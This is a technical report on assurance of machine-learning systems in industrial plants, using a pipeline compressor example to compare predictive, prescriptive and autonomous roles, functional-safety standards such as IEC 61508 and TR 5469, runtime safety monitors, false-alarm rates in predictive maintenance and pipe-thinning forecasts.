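# Assurance requirements for predictive, prescriptive and autonomous AI in industrial systems

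## The three roles of AI in an industrial system

Industrial AI is the use of artificial intelligence, mostly machine learning, in plants, pipelines, warehouses and other places where computers monitor or control physical equipment. Engineers call these computers and the devices attached to them operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office IT. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, such as years of sensor readings, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Companies use these models to detect wear in rotating machines, run cooling plant and steer vehicles. The models make mistakes, and in OT a mistake can damage equipment or injure a worker. Before relying on a model, a company needs assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

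What that evidence has to show depends on what happens to the model's output. US law defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies took over that wording in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), their guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. The three nouns correspond roughly to three roles:

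- **Predictive AI** estimates a present or future condition, such as a fault or the remaining life of a part, and leaves the response to others.
- **Prescriptive AI** recommends an action, which a person must approve or carry out.
- **Autonomous AI** changes the physical process, or moves a machine, without approval of each action.

This report uses "autonomous" broadly. Under the definition above, a model that adjusts one valve within fixed limits is autonomous because nobody approves the adjustment. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), reserves the term for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated, and calls the rest "highly automated".

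### One compressor, one wrong output

A hypothetical gas compressor at a pipeline station illustrates the three roles. A sensor on the housing of its shaft bearings measures vibration. A worn bearing vibrates differently from a sound one, often well before it fails, so a model trained on old readings and repair records can estimate when the bearing will fail. In the predictive role, the software only sends this estimate to the maintenance team. In the prescriptive role, it displays a recommendation on the operator's screen to cut the compressor's speed by 15%. In the autonomous role, it sends the lower speed directly to the motor drive.

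If the sensor's mounting comes loose, the signal gets rougher and the model predicts that the bearing will soon fail, even though the bearing is fine.

With predictive AI, a maintenance planner receives a false warning and has days to deal with it. A technician can take a reading with a handheld meter, check the bearing's temperature or listen to the machine. CISA recommends training staff to test an AI's output this way, with other sensors and their own senses. The check has to be independent of the loose sensor, which would only repeat the mistake. If nobody checks, the team replaces a good bearing, and the station loses some money and running time.

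CISA works through a similar case, a fictional generator for which the AI should give 30 days' warning of a failure. The only risk CISA lists there is premature replacement. Missing a real fault is a worse error, because the team would not get the 30 days' warning.

Prescriptive AI turns the same false estimate into advice to slow the compressor down, which may be unsafe. If a centrifugal compressor runs too slowly against the pressure in the pipe downstream, gas can flow backwards through it in repeated bursts. Engineers call this surge, and it can damage bearings and seals, so following the advice could damage a healthy bearing. The operator can prevent this by rejecting the advice, and the speed doesn't change until they respond. They have no deadline, but with the screen warning of imminent bearing failure, they probably feel they have only a few minutes.

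Whether those minutes help depends on the operator. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator, treats as a key question whether the operator has the time, experience and knowledge to recognise a wrong output. Adelard points out that a company may be buying the AI precisely to raise throughput or to employ less skilled operators. It also considers advice harder to check than information, because an operator can usually verify a temperature some other way, but the reasons behind a recommendation may not be available to anyone.

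With autonomous AI, the drive starts slowing the shaft within seconds, and the operator may not notice the falling speed. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. The remaining safeguards are mostly other equipment. The conventional speed controller can refuse any setting below a fixed minimum. An anti-surge controller can open a valve that sends gas from the outlet back to the inlet, which keeps the flow up. If both fail, a trip can shut the machine down. Each of these must work without relying on the AI or the loose sensor.

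### The vocabulary of assurance

Safety engineers call a condition that can lead to harm, such as surge, a *hazard*. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Dstl adds exposure, meaning how many systems are running and for how long. Exposure is easy to underrate during a trial. If a dangerous error occurs on average once in 1,000 machine-months, a one-month trial on one compressor will almost certainly miss it, but a company that runs 200 compressors for ten years should expect about 24 such errors.

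A *safety function*, such as the compressor's trip, is meant to prevent or limit a hazardous event. Engineers grade safety functions by how reliable they must be. Ordinary speed control is not a safety function because its purpose is to move gas, although a bad speed command can create a hazard.

A *fallback* is whatever takes over when someone rejects the AI or switches it off: a conventional controller, manual operation or a safe state such as a stopped machine. CISA wants one for every process that AI runs. Adelard doubts that a conventional system can often serve as the fallback, because a plant that could use conventional software would have done so in the first place, and therefore expects a person to take over. That seems too pessimistic for the compressor, which ran well on a conventional speed controller before anyone added a model, but it fits a robot that navigates by camera better.

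People can oversee an AI in two main ways. Under *human approval*, often called "human in the loop", the system takes no action until a person accepts it. Under *human supervision*, or "human on the loop", the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. Adelard considers approval more realistic for nuclear sites, but concedes that it may not suit rapid decisions or large volumes of data.

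An *assurance case* uses evidence to make a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For the compressor, the main claim might be that the model can safely set the speed anywhere between 80% and 100% of the rated value. Narrower claims about the sensor, the model, the speed limit and the trip would support it, each with its own evidence. This would include process evidence, about how the developers built and checked the system, and product evidence, about how the finished system performs in tests. Dstl also tells assessors to look for evidence against the system, and says that anyone who finds none probably hasn't looked hard enough. A good case gives a decision-maker grounds for a certain level of confidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the system is safe.

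Adelard concludes that engineers are very unlikely to build enough confidence in the AI component alone, so the justification has to come mainly from the wider system, including the people in it. Developers rarely have a full specification of what a learned model should do, they cannot list all the ways it might fail, and a small change in input can produce a surprising change in output. Nuclear safety requires more confidence than forecasting wear on a spare pump, but the conclusion fits the compressor reasonably well. In the autonomous case, a tested minimum speed does more to prevent surge than another point of accuracy in the bearing model.

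### The four stages of automation

The three roles resemble an earlier framework from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) helps designers decide which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages. On the compressor, *information acquisition* is the sensor sampling the vibration, *information analysis* is the estimate that the bearing will fail, *action selection* is the choice of a 15% speed cut, and *action implementation* is the drive slowing the shaft.

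Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. *Levels of automation*, a page on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' PetroWiki, gives a revised version of an earlier scale by Sheridan and Verplank, with eight steps from human control to full computer control. For assurance, the important difference is between the fifth and sixth steps. At the fifth, the computer chooses an action and performs it if a human approves, while at the sixth it performs the action unless a human disapproves. The operator's screen could look almost the same at both steps, with a single button. But if the computer chooses to slow a compressor while the operator is away, the compressor keeps its speed at the fifth step and slows down at the sixth. A system that waits 30 seconds for a veto is therefore autonomous under the definitions above, even if the veto button is prominent.

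| Role | Last stage the AI system automates | Closest level in Adelard's scheme | If nobody responds to the false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Information analysis | Information | Speed stays the same |
| Prescriptive | Action selection | Advice | Speed stays the same |
| Autonomous | Action implementation | Limited control or full autonomy | Compressor slows down |

The right-hand column applies only to false alarms. When the model misses a real fault, doing nothing is the dangerous option in all three roles.

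Adelard's levels differ from the table in one respect. Adelard counts predictive maintenance as advice, whereas the table would put a bare forecast under information. Adelard's classification has some merit, because "the bearing will fail in 30 days" is nearly the same as "replace the bearing this month", and a planner may treat them as the same message. It is sensible to classify a particular product by what it displays. A product is predictive if it shows a condition and an estimate of remaining life, and prescriptive if it fills in a work order for someone to sign.

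The stages describe what the machine does better than they predict what the operator will do. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what observers find in real ones. Experiments are needed to determine how operators respond to a diagnosis as opposed to a recommendation.

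### Why the role belongs to the use

Whether the bearing model is predictive, prescriptive or autonomous depends on the connections and procedures around it. All three versions of the compressor could use the same trained parameters.

Suppose an engineer adds one line of ordinary logic that trips the compressor if the estimated chance of failure within 24 hours passes 90%. The supplier still sells the product as predictive maintenance, and the model has not been retrained, but a wrong estimate can now stop the compressor without human review. Because the forecast now controls a machine, the company needs the same evidence it would require for any other controller. Accuracy figures from the model's use as a maintenance aid are not enough, because a false alarm rate that is a minor nuisance to a planner could be intolerable when each false alarm cuts the gas supply.

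The risk also depends on whether the new trip supplements or replaces the old one. If the conventional vibration trip stays in place, the worst the AI can add is a needless shutdown, which may have consequences along the pipeline. If the engineer removes the conventional trip to avoid duplication, the forecast becomes a safety function, and there may be no other protection if it misses a fault.

A site's procedures can change an AI system's role, just as its wiring can. If operators must accept every recommendation within a minute, they have no real power of approval, and a prescriptive system is in effect autonomous. An assessor can determine the actual role by tracing the system's output to the motor or valve and checking whether anyone can reject it along the way. Technical barriers can also keep a system in its intended role. For example, CISA describes a maintenance system that has read-only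 access to plant data, so it cannot send commands.

One product can also fill several roles at once. The compressor software might forecast wear, suggest a repair date and slightly reduce the compressor's speed in the meantime. Adelard accepts that a single system may span several of its levels. Each use then needs its own analysis, because labelling the whole product predictive would hide the fact that it also controls the speed.

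### Severity is a separate question

Other things being equal, autonomous AI tends to be the most dangerous of the three roles, because autonomy removes a chance for a person to catch an error. But systems often differ in other ways that affect danger, so a system's role alone is not enough to judge how dangerous it is.

If the pipeline station also had an AI controlling the ventilation fan in its office, that AI would be autonomous, because nobody would approve the fan's speed. Its worst output would leave the staff hot and waste some electricity. Adelard would call this a failure that the system can tolerate. Every output the AI can produce is safe, so nobody needs to detect the wrong ones. Adelard cautions that the same would be true of a random number generator, so the company would still have to check whether the AI controls the fan better than a thermostat would.

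A forecast that a compressor's bearing is good for another six months is only a number on a screen, but a planner may cancel next week's inspection because of it. If the forecast is wrong, the bearing goes on wearing, and in a bad case the shaft shifts, a seal fails and flammable gas escapes. Nobody has a reason to look for the error during the six months that seem available to catch it, and the cancelled inspection was the best chance of finding it. Adelard makes the related point that diagnostic software can affect safety even when it cannot trip the plant, because operators draw conclusions from its output.

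An assessor therefore has to establish both the AI's role and the severity of its errors. The role shows how an error would reach the equipment and who could interrupt it. Severity depends on the worst harm that could plausibly follow, and together with likelihood and exposure it determines how strong the evidence must be. Severity can change even when the model and its role stay the same. For example, if the planner may use the forecast to bring an inspection forward but never to postpone one, a missed fault leaves the station with the same inspections it had before it used the AI.

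## How functional-safety standards treat an AI component

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working when needed. On the compressor, these include the trip and the anti-surge controller. The basic standard for such systems is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508. *AI at work* (2021), a review of technical standards for AI, lists IEC 61511 as the corresponding standard for the process industry, which includes refineries and chemical works. Under both standards, a company estimates how often a hazardous event would happen and how bad it would be, then works out how reliable its protection has to be.

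### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades the reliability of a safety function using four safety integrity levels (SILs). A trip may sit idle for years, so its level depends on the chance that it fails on a *demand*, an occasion when the plant needs it to act. This measure applies to functions that face no more than one demand a year. For functions that act more often or continuously, the level depends on the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

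| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

A SIL 2 trip therefore makes the accident it guards against 100 to 1,000 times rarer.

The probabilities mainly describe hardware, which fails at random as it wears out. Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements or code, and it will fail again whenever the same conditions return. Engineers call this a *systematic failure*, and only a change to the design or the way people use the system removes it. Nobody can measure the rate of such mistakes in advance, so IEC 61508 also requires development methods, such as written requirements and tests traceable to them, that become stricter with each SIL. These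 methods are hard to apply to a learned model because nobody wrote down its rules.

A model's accuracy doesn't establish a SIL. Suppose a learned surge detector misses 1 in 200 of the surges in its test data. That miss rate is within the SIL 2 range, but the test data contain only surges that somebody recorded, and the next one may come with a gas mixture that wasn't in the model's training data. The detector could then miss every surge until someone retrains it.

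### The grid in TR 5469

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC tried to connect these standards to AI in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), usually known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it offers information and sets no requirements. In it, ISO/IEC notes that mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it.

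The report gives an example classification grid. One axis is the *usage level*, which depends on whether the AI is part of a safety function and whether it can make decisions automatically. The compressor examples below are illustrative.

| Usage level | Use of the AI | Example on the compressor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automatic decisions possible | A model decides when to trip the machine |
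| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model reports a faulty trip sensor to a technician |
| B1 | Only in developing the safety system, where the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool drafts the trip logic |
| B2 | Only in developing the safety system, where the resulting function cannot decide automatically | A tool drafts the sensor diagnostics |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A model sets the speed, and a conventional trip stands behind it |
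| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and behaviour control | A model summarises fuel use from a copy of the plant data |

The other axis is the *technology class*. For Class I technology, engineers can use existing functional-safety standards for development and review. For Class II, those standards cover part of the work, and engineers can identify extra methods for the rest. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. One product can contain components of several classes. In an ISO/IEC example, a neural network's underlying C++ libraries are Class I, while the deep-learning model that runs on them is more likely Class II or III. A simple linear formula with coefficients that an engineer chose and checked would be Class I.

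At Levels A to C, a company can apply existing standards to Class I technology, needs additional measures for Class II, and has no recognised route for Class III. It must also train the model before use and keep it fixed during operation. At Level D, existing standards are enough for any class, and the model may keep learning while in use.

For technology that existing standards don't fully cover, ISO/IEC splits the AI into three stages: acquiring data, learning from them, and producing outputs. Developers choose desirable properties for each stage, then methods for achieving them and criteria for accepting the results. For the surge detector, they might require data from every gas mixture the station handles, consistent results when they repeat the training, and an answer within a tenth of a second. They can then use an assurance case to argue that meeting these criteria makes the risk acceptable.

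### Where the three roles fall

The three roles describe who acts on an AI's output, while the grid's usage levels describe how that output relates to a safety function, so a role doesn't determine a level. Autonomous AI is at A1 if it operates the trip but usually at C if it adjusts the speed. Prescriptive AI is also usually at C, because an operator who follows bad advice may push the compressor into surge and activate the trip. ISO/IEC's example of Level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system.

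Predictive AI is harder to place. A bearing forecast belongs at Level D only if nobody uses it to make decisions about the protection or about what places demands on the protection. Running the forecast on a separate computer with read-only data isn't enough to ensure this. If a planner postpones an inspection because of the forecast, that adds to the demands on the trip, and a firewall doesn't prevent it.

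ISO/IEC assigns Level C to AI that only adds protection, as long as its failure isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A forecasting model wired to a trip is therefore at Level C if the conventional vibration trip stays in place. Without the conventional trip, the same model is at Level A1.

The AI system in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) shows how much can depend on the choice between C and D. It is designed for ships taking on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into a confined space, the system estimates the leak rate and forecasts how the gas will spread, with a margin of uncertainty. Operators can then act before the concentration reaches the flammable limit, the point at which a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves. On data from experiments in an open-ended channel,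 the average error in predicted concentration was about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01.

Flehmig and colleagues put the system at Level D because the shutdown works independently of it. A wrong forecast can't stop the valves from closing. But Level C seems the better fit, because the forecast is meant to help operators avoid the shutdown, which means changing its demand rate. If operators came to trust reassuring forecasts and waited longer before acting, the shutdown would have to work more often. At Level C, the developers would need a fixed model and, unless it counted as Class I, additional evidence about how it behaves.

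Steimers and Bömer, German occupational-safety specialists, criticised the grid in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* while ISO and IEC were still drafting it. They objected that the usage levels ignore the risk from the whole system. They also found the classes nearly circular, because a component's class depends on compliance with existing standards, and gaps in those standards were the reason for writing TR 5469. The published version keeps both features. The first objection matters little if a company sets the SIL separately, since the SIL reflects the risk. The second is more serious, because one assessor could put a neural network in Class II and another in Class III, depending on how much they trust newer test methods.

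### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning the material into a technical specification, TS 22440. They began with a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, but deleted that project in May 2024 and divided the work into requirements, guidance and examples of application.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is unfinished. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development in October 2026. A company therefore can't yet claim compliance with a published version.

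The series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI tools for designing safety functions. Conventional protection around an AI controller is probably the most immediately useful of these for industrial operators. According to *Artificial intelligence*, DIN's project entry for Part 1, companies should use the document together with the functional-safety standards that already apply to them, so it won't replace IEC 61508. AI and functional-safety specialists are writing the series in a joint working group, according to BSI, the British standards body.

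### A protection-layer calculation

A *protection layer* is an independent safeguard that can stop an error from becoming an accident. To estimate how often accidents will happen, engineers multiply the frequency of the initiating error by each layer's probability of failure. This calculation helps show how AI affects a plant's accident rate.

Suppose the compressor's AI recommends a dangerously low speed 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator misses 1 in 10 of these errors, which is a common planning assumption and one that experiments on operators can test. If the operator accepts the advice, an automatic shutdown should stop the machine before surge damages it. With a weak shutdown that fails 1 time in 10, the accident rate is:

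0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, or one accident in 1,000 years.

Other arrangements change one or two of the factors.

| Arrangement | Dangerous outputs a year | Chance that the check before the shutdown fails | Chance that the shutdown fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves, weak shutdown | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Operator approves, better shutdown | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
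| AI acts alone, better shutdown | 0.1 | No check | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Operator sees only the AI's display, better shutdown | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| AI acts alone, independent speed limit, better shutdown | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Letting the AI act without approval raises the accident rate tenfold, even though the model is no worse. The company can restore the old rate either by using a shutdown that fails 1 time in 1,000, the most reliable end of SIL 2, or by adding an independent speed limit that fails 1 time in 10.

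The operator in the fourth row gives no protection, because any error that misleads the AI also appears on the display. An operator counts as protection only if they have separate information, such as a flow gauge that the AI doesn't use, and the time and training to act on it. ISO/IEC cautions that a person overseeing a system may not reduce the risk enough and can even increase it. In its example, a driver doesn't notice black ice, can't understand why the automated car is driving so carefully, and takes over.

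Multiplying the failure probabilities also requires the layers to fail independently. Suppose 5% of the dangerous outputs come from a faulty sensor that also misleads the operator and disables the shutdown. Those outputs alone would cause 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 accidents a year, 50 times the rate in the table's second row. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this multiplication naive. They see no feasible way to validate independence, and note that some situations are hard for every component to interpret. An assessor can at least look for shared sensors, power supplies, networks and software.

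Predictive AI can raise the accident rate even if it never gives a command. Suppose a machine's bearing becomes dangerously worn once in 20 years, inspections miss 1 case in 10, and the automatic trip that should stop the machine fails 1 time in 100. The accident rate is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00005 a year. If the company replaces the inspections with a forecast that misses 3 cases in 10, the rate triples to 0.00015 a year.

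### The limit on ordinary control systems

Making the model ten times better would also restore the original rate for the autonomous compressor. This might be the cheapest option, but the improvement is difficult to prove. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if all we know about a system is that it has run for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. Demonstrating a rate below 0.01 dangerous outputs a year with 95% confidence would take about 300 machine-years without a dangerous output. A fleet of 200 compressors could collect that in 18 months, but retraining the model or moving it to different compressors would weaken the evidence.

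Engineers can supplement testing of conventional software with an understanding of how the program works. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that strong prior confidence based on this understanding lets the same amount of testing support a claim of reliable operation for about ten times as long. They doubt that engineers can have such confidence in machine-learning components, because nobody understands well enough how those components work.

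IEC 61511 limits how low a failure rate a company may claim for its *basic process control system*, which runs the plant day to day and is distinct from the safety system. Unless the company has built the control system to the safety standard, it must assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is about 0.09 a year, or one every 11 years. If an analyst treats the AI as part of the control system, the same limit applies. The AI's rate of 0.1 a year is therefore almost the lowest that the company could use, even if the supplier promises only one dangerous output a century.

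An ordinary control system can also serve as a protection layer, for example by blocking low speeds, but the company may claim a risk reduction of at most a factor of 10 for it. This limit follows from the SIL bands, because a larger claim would amount to claiming SIL 1 without doing the SIL 1 work. Another reason for the limit is that staff change ordinary control systems often and test them less formally than safety systems. The company can claim the factor of 10 in the table for a speed limit in a conventional controller only if a fault in the AI or its hardware can't disable that speed limit.

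To claim more, the company would have to build that layer to the safety standard. This is routine engineering for a conventional speed limit, but it would put the learned model back in Class II or III, which is a good reason to spend the money on the limit.

### How a runtime monitor works

That speed limit is a simple *runtime monitor*, a separately assured component that checks a controller during operation and can override it. Bloomfield and Rushby call such components guards.

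1. The complex controller, in this case the AI, proposes a new speed, say 70% of the rated value.
2. A simple checker reads the flow and pressure from its own sensors and calculates how close the proposed speed would bring the machine to surge.
3. A switching rule compares the result with a fixed margin. If the margin is too small, the proposed speed never reaches the motor drive.
4. The fallback takes over. A conventional controller holds a safe speed, and the anti-surge valve opens if necessary.

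The switching rule also has to specify when the AI regains control. If that happened as soon as the speed was safe, the AI might immediately propose 70% again, and control would pass back and forth between it and the fallback. A cautious rule leaves the fallback in control until an operator has found the cause.

Flehmig and colleagues take three architectures from TR 5469. The first switches from the AI to a backup. The second limits the AI to a safe range of actions. If the AI chose 70% and the safe minimum were 80%, for example, the monitor would raise the value to 80% and let the AI carry on. The third compares or combines the outputs of several learned models, which helps less if they were all trained on the same flawed data.

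With the monitor in place, engineers can show that the compressor won't surge by relying mainly on strong evidence about the checker, the switch and the fallback, even if the AI model sometimes proposes dangerous speeds. The checker can be simple because it doesn't have to understand the bearing or find the best speed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, compare this with a nuclear reactor, where a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to monitor the core's state.

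The checker needs sensing that is independent of the AI, or one bad sensor could cause errors in both. It also needs enough time to act. For example, if surge begins at 75% of rated speed, the drive can slow the shaft by 2 percentage points a second. If the checker takes half a second to react and the valve takes two seconds to open, the shaft can lose another 5 points before the protection takes effect. The checker must therefore act at 80% or above.

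The third condition is that the fallback can reach a safe state. A stopped compressor is safe in itself, though customers may lose their gas supply. A vehicle that stops in a busy lane may not be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that even a nuclear shutdown can require expert operators as well as automatic action.

A monitor can also interrupt production by reacting to harmless fluctuations, and staff may then be tempted to widen its limits or switch it off. Some designs divide the checking into parts. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) prepared an assurance template for Dstl that has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On the compressor, the first guard might check that the AI was trained on the current gas mixture, the second that the sensors work, and the third that the proposed speed is safe.

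### When the monitor needs learned perception

Conventional instruments can easily measure flow and pressure, but people and vehicles are much harder to recognise, and a mobile machine may need a learned model to find them in camera images. If the monitor also depends on learned perception, engineers have to assure a second model that they don't fully understand. If the monitor instead checks the AI's actions against the AI's own perception of the surroundings, it will miss any person the AI has missed.

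Bloomfield and Rushby raise this objection themselves and illustrate it with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching its classification of her between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never established where she was going. Even a perfect check on the car's planned path would have used the same unreliable information.

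Engineers can sometimes change the task so that the monitor doesn't need learned perception. For example, a conventional navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted area, and a shuttle bus can run on its own track instead of sharing a road. Such changes are easier at industrial sites, because their owners can put up fences and close lanes.

Where the machine must share space, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend *defence in depth*, which means several layers of different kinds. Their model is the nuclear plant, where a control system runs the reactor, a limitation system keeps it within safe limits, and a strongly assured shutdown system stops it if the first two fail. In a vehicle, a second learned system could monitor the main one, with conventional emergency braking as a backup to both. The safety claim would depend on the emergency braking. The second learned system would handle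 most problems more smoothly, so the vehicle would rarely have to brake hard.

Simple emergency braking doesn't cover every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which existing systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. They propose dividing the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it may drive, into small, precisely defined sets called micro-ODDs. Each set would have its own conventional backup. Radar with emergency braking might suit slow traffic, for example, while a fast road might need longer-range sensing and early speed control. An assured detector would choose between the backups. Bloomfield and Rushby think its job may be simple enough to do without AI, but they haven't demonstrated this.

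## Predicting equipment failure and pipe thinning

In predictive maintenance, a model estimates when equipment will fail so that staff can repair it first. CISA's fictional generator assessment, in which the company wants 30 days' warning of a failure, also shows how a company might specify such a system. The company needs the generator's past sensor readings and maintenance records, enough computing capacity to process plant data in near-real time, and "reliable predictive failure detection". It must also protect the data, log every access or change, keep data collection within 80% of the network's bandwidth, and make false alarms rare and informative enough not to wear operators out. CISA counts the project a success if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15%, and overall equipment effectiveness, which combines running time, speed and quality, rises by 10%.

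This list doesn't limit how many failures the model may miss. The company could meet the cost target just by inspecting the generator less often, and if the generator rarely fails, the extra risk might not show up in the downtime figures for years. Anyone who reuses the template should add a maximum miss rate.

They should also check that 30 days' warning is physically possible. Maintenance engineers call the time between a fault's first detectable sign and the failure the P–F interval. *An Integrated Risk-Informed Multicriteria Approach for Determining Optimal Inspection Periods* applies this concept to protective sensors. Suppose a generator fault becomes detectable 45 days before failure and the model checks for it once a month. The first check that can find it will come between 45 and 15 days before the failure, so even a perfect model gives 30 days' warning only about half the time.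 Daily checks would solve this, but each extra check could raise a false alarm.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company has 100 machines and checks each of them once a month for ten months, which makes 1,000 checks. In 10 of those checks, the machine really is about to fail. The model detects 90% of impending failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the checks on healthy machines. The company then gets:

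- 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms, and 1 miss
- 990 × 0.05 = 49.5, or about 50 false alarms

Only 9 of the 59 alarms are right, which is about 15%. The maintenance team receives about six alarms a month, and five of them are false.

The model is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance of impending failure from 1% to 15% and no alarm lowers it to about 0.1%. But its 95% overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value, because a model that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time. *Decision-Aware Multi-Horizon Fault Prediction for Photovoltaic Inverters* makes a similar point about solar equipment, where a model with strong test results can still raise too many alarms or warn too late.

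Published tests often contain far more failures than a working plant does, so they can understate the share of alarms that would be false in use. *A Systematic Review of Digital Twin-Driven Predictive Maintenance in Industrial Engineering* (2025) reports a test of a fault detector on 2,678 records, of which 28% were faulty. The detector found 743 faults, missed 2 and raised 125 false alarms, so 86% of its alarms were right. If only 1% of the records had been faulty, about 13% of its alarms would have been right at the same error rates. *Continual Learning at the Edge* (2025) describes a trial of a warning system on 50 production runs at a cheese factory, 24 of which were defective. In that trial, 17 of the system's 21 alarms were right, but with one defective run in 100 and the same error rates, only about 4% would be.

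A false alarm rate also means little without the number of checks. In *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), an AI agent raised one false alarm in 20 tests on mostly healthy signals. Its developers considered this 5% rate much better than that of existing systems, but acknowledged that the agent would raise more false alarms if it ran longer on healthy data. At 5% per check, an agent that checked a healthy machine hourly would average more than one false alarm a day.

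### Ignored alarms and cancelled inspections

False alarms can lead to harm when technicians stop responding to warnings. CISA warns that alarm errors distract operators and add to their mental load. A technician who has opened several healthy machines in a row also has good reason to doubt the next warning. If that warning is real and the technician ignores it, the machine can fail even though the model detected the fault.

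A company can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the model raises an alarm, but the model then misses more failures. To choose the alarm threshold, developers need a separate cost for each type of error. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) gives representative costs for computer-controlled machine tools: $25,000 for a missed failure, $500 for a false alarm and $5,000 for a scheduled repair after a correct warning. At these costs, following up an alarm saves money on average when the chance of failure is above about 2.4%, so an alarm that is right 15% of the time is worth checking.

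The table applies those costs to the 1,000 checks.

| Setting | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Alarms that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model, repair after failure | 0 | 0 | 10 | None raised | $250,000 |
| 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 9 | 50 | 1 | 15% | $95,000 |
| 80% detection, 1% false alarms | 8 | 10 | 2 | 44% | $95,000 |

The two models cost the same, but the second misses twice as many failures. If a failure could injure someone, the first model is better, provided technicians follow up its alarms. If they ignore more than about one in nine alarms, the first model leads to fewer repairs than the second would if they followed up every alarm. The company should therefore record how many alarms its staff investigate, as well as how many the model raises.

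Harm can also occur when the model raises no alarm and someone cancels an inspection as a result. Suppose a scheduled inspection and a forecast each detect 9 in 10 impending failures. If their misses are independent, using both leaves 1 failure in 100 undetected. If the forecast replaces the inspection, 1 in 10 goes undetected, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a faint fault is hard for both to find, but an inspector can also notice a cracked bracket or an oil leak that no sensor measures. Harm from a cancelled inspection is also harder to trace than harm from an ignored alarm, because the alarm is recorded but there is no evidence of what the inspector would have found.

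### Setting requirements for pipe-wall forecasts

*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*, from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, covers the reliability of AI that predicts pipe thinning from corrosion at petroleum and chemical plants. The second edition (2021) appears to be the latest. Its method starts with what the plant needs and works down to the model and its data.

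In the pipe case, a model estimates a pipe's current wall thickness from data such as the pipe's contents, pressure and flow rate. A maintenance engineer uses the estimate, along with other sensor data, to decide whether to measure the wall. The Liaison Council sets requirements at three levels.

| Level | Safety | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Quality in use, for the whole system | Don't overlook a pipe that needs measuring | Avoid unnecessary maintenance |
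| External quality, for the model's output | Limit errors that make the wall seem thicker than it is | Limit errors that make the wall seem thinner than it is |
| Internal quality, for development and operation | Data, tests and maintenance strict enough for the safety target | Data, tests and maintenance strict enough for the performance target |

The middle row is the most useful. An average error would treat overestimates and underestimates alike, but only an overestimate can leave a dangerously thin pipe in service. For example, suppose a pipe needs replacing at 5.0 mm and engineers measure it once the forecast falls to 6.0 mm. If the forecast is 1.2 mm too high, the wall can already be down to 4.8 mm when they measure it, whereas a forecast that is 1.2 mm too low leads them to measure a pipe that still has 7.2 mm. The safety requirement is therefore that the model almost never overestimates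 wall thickness by more than 1.0 mm.

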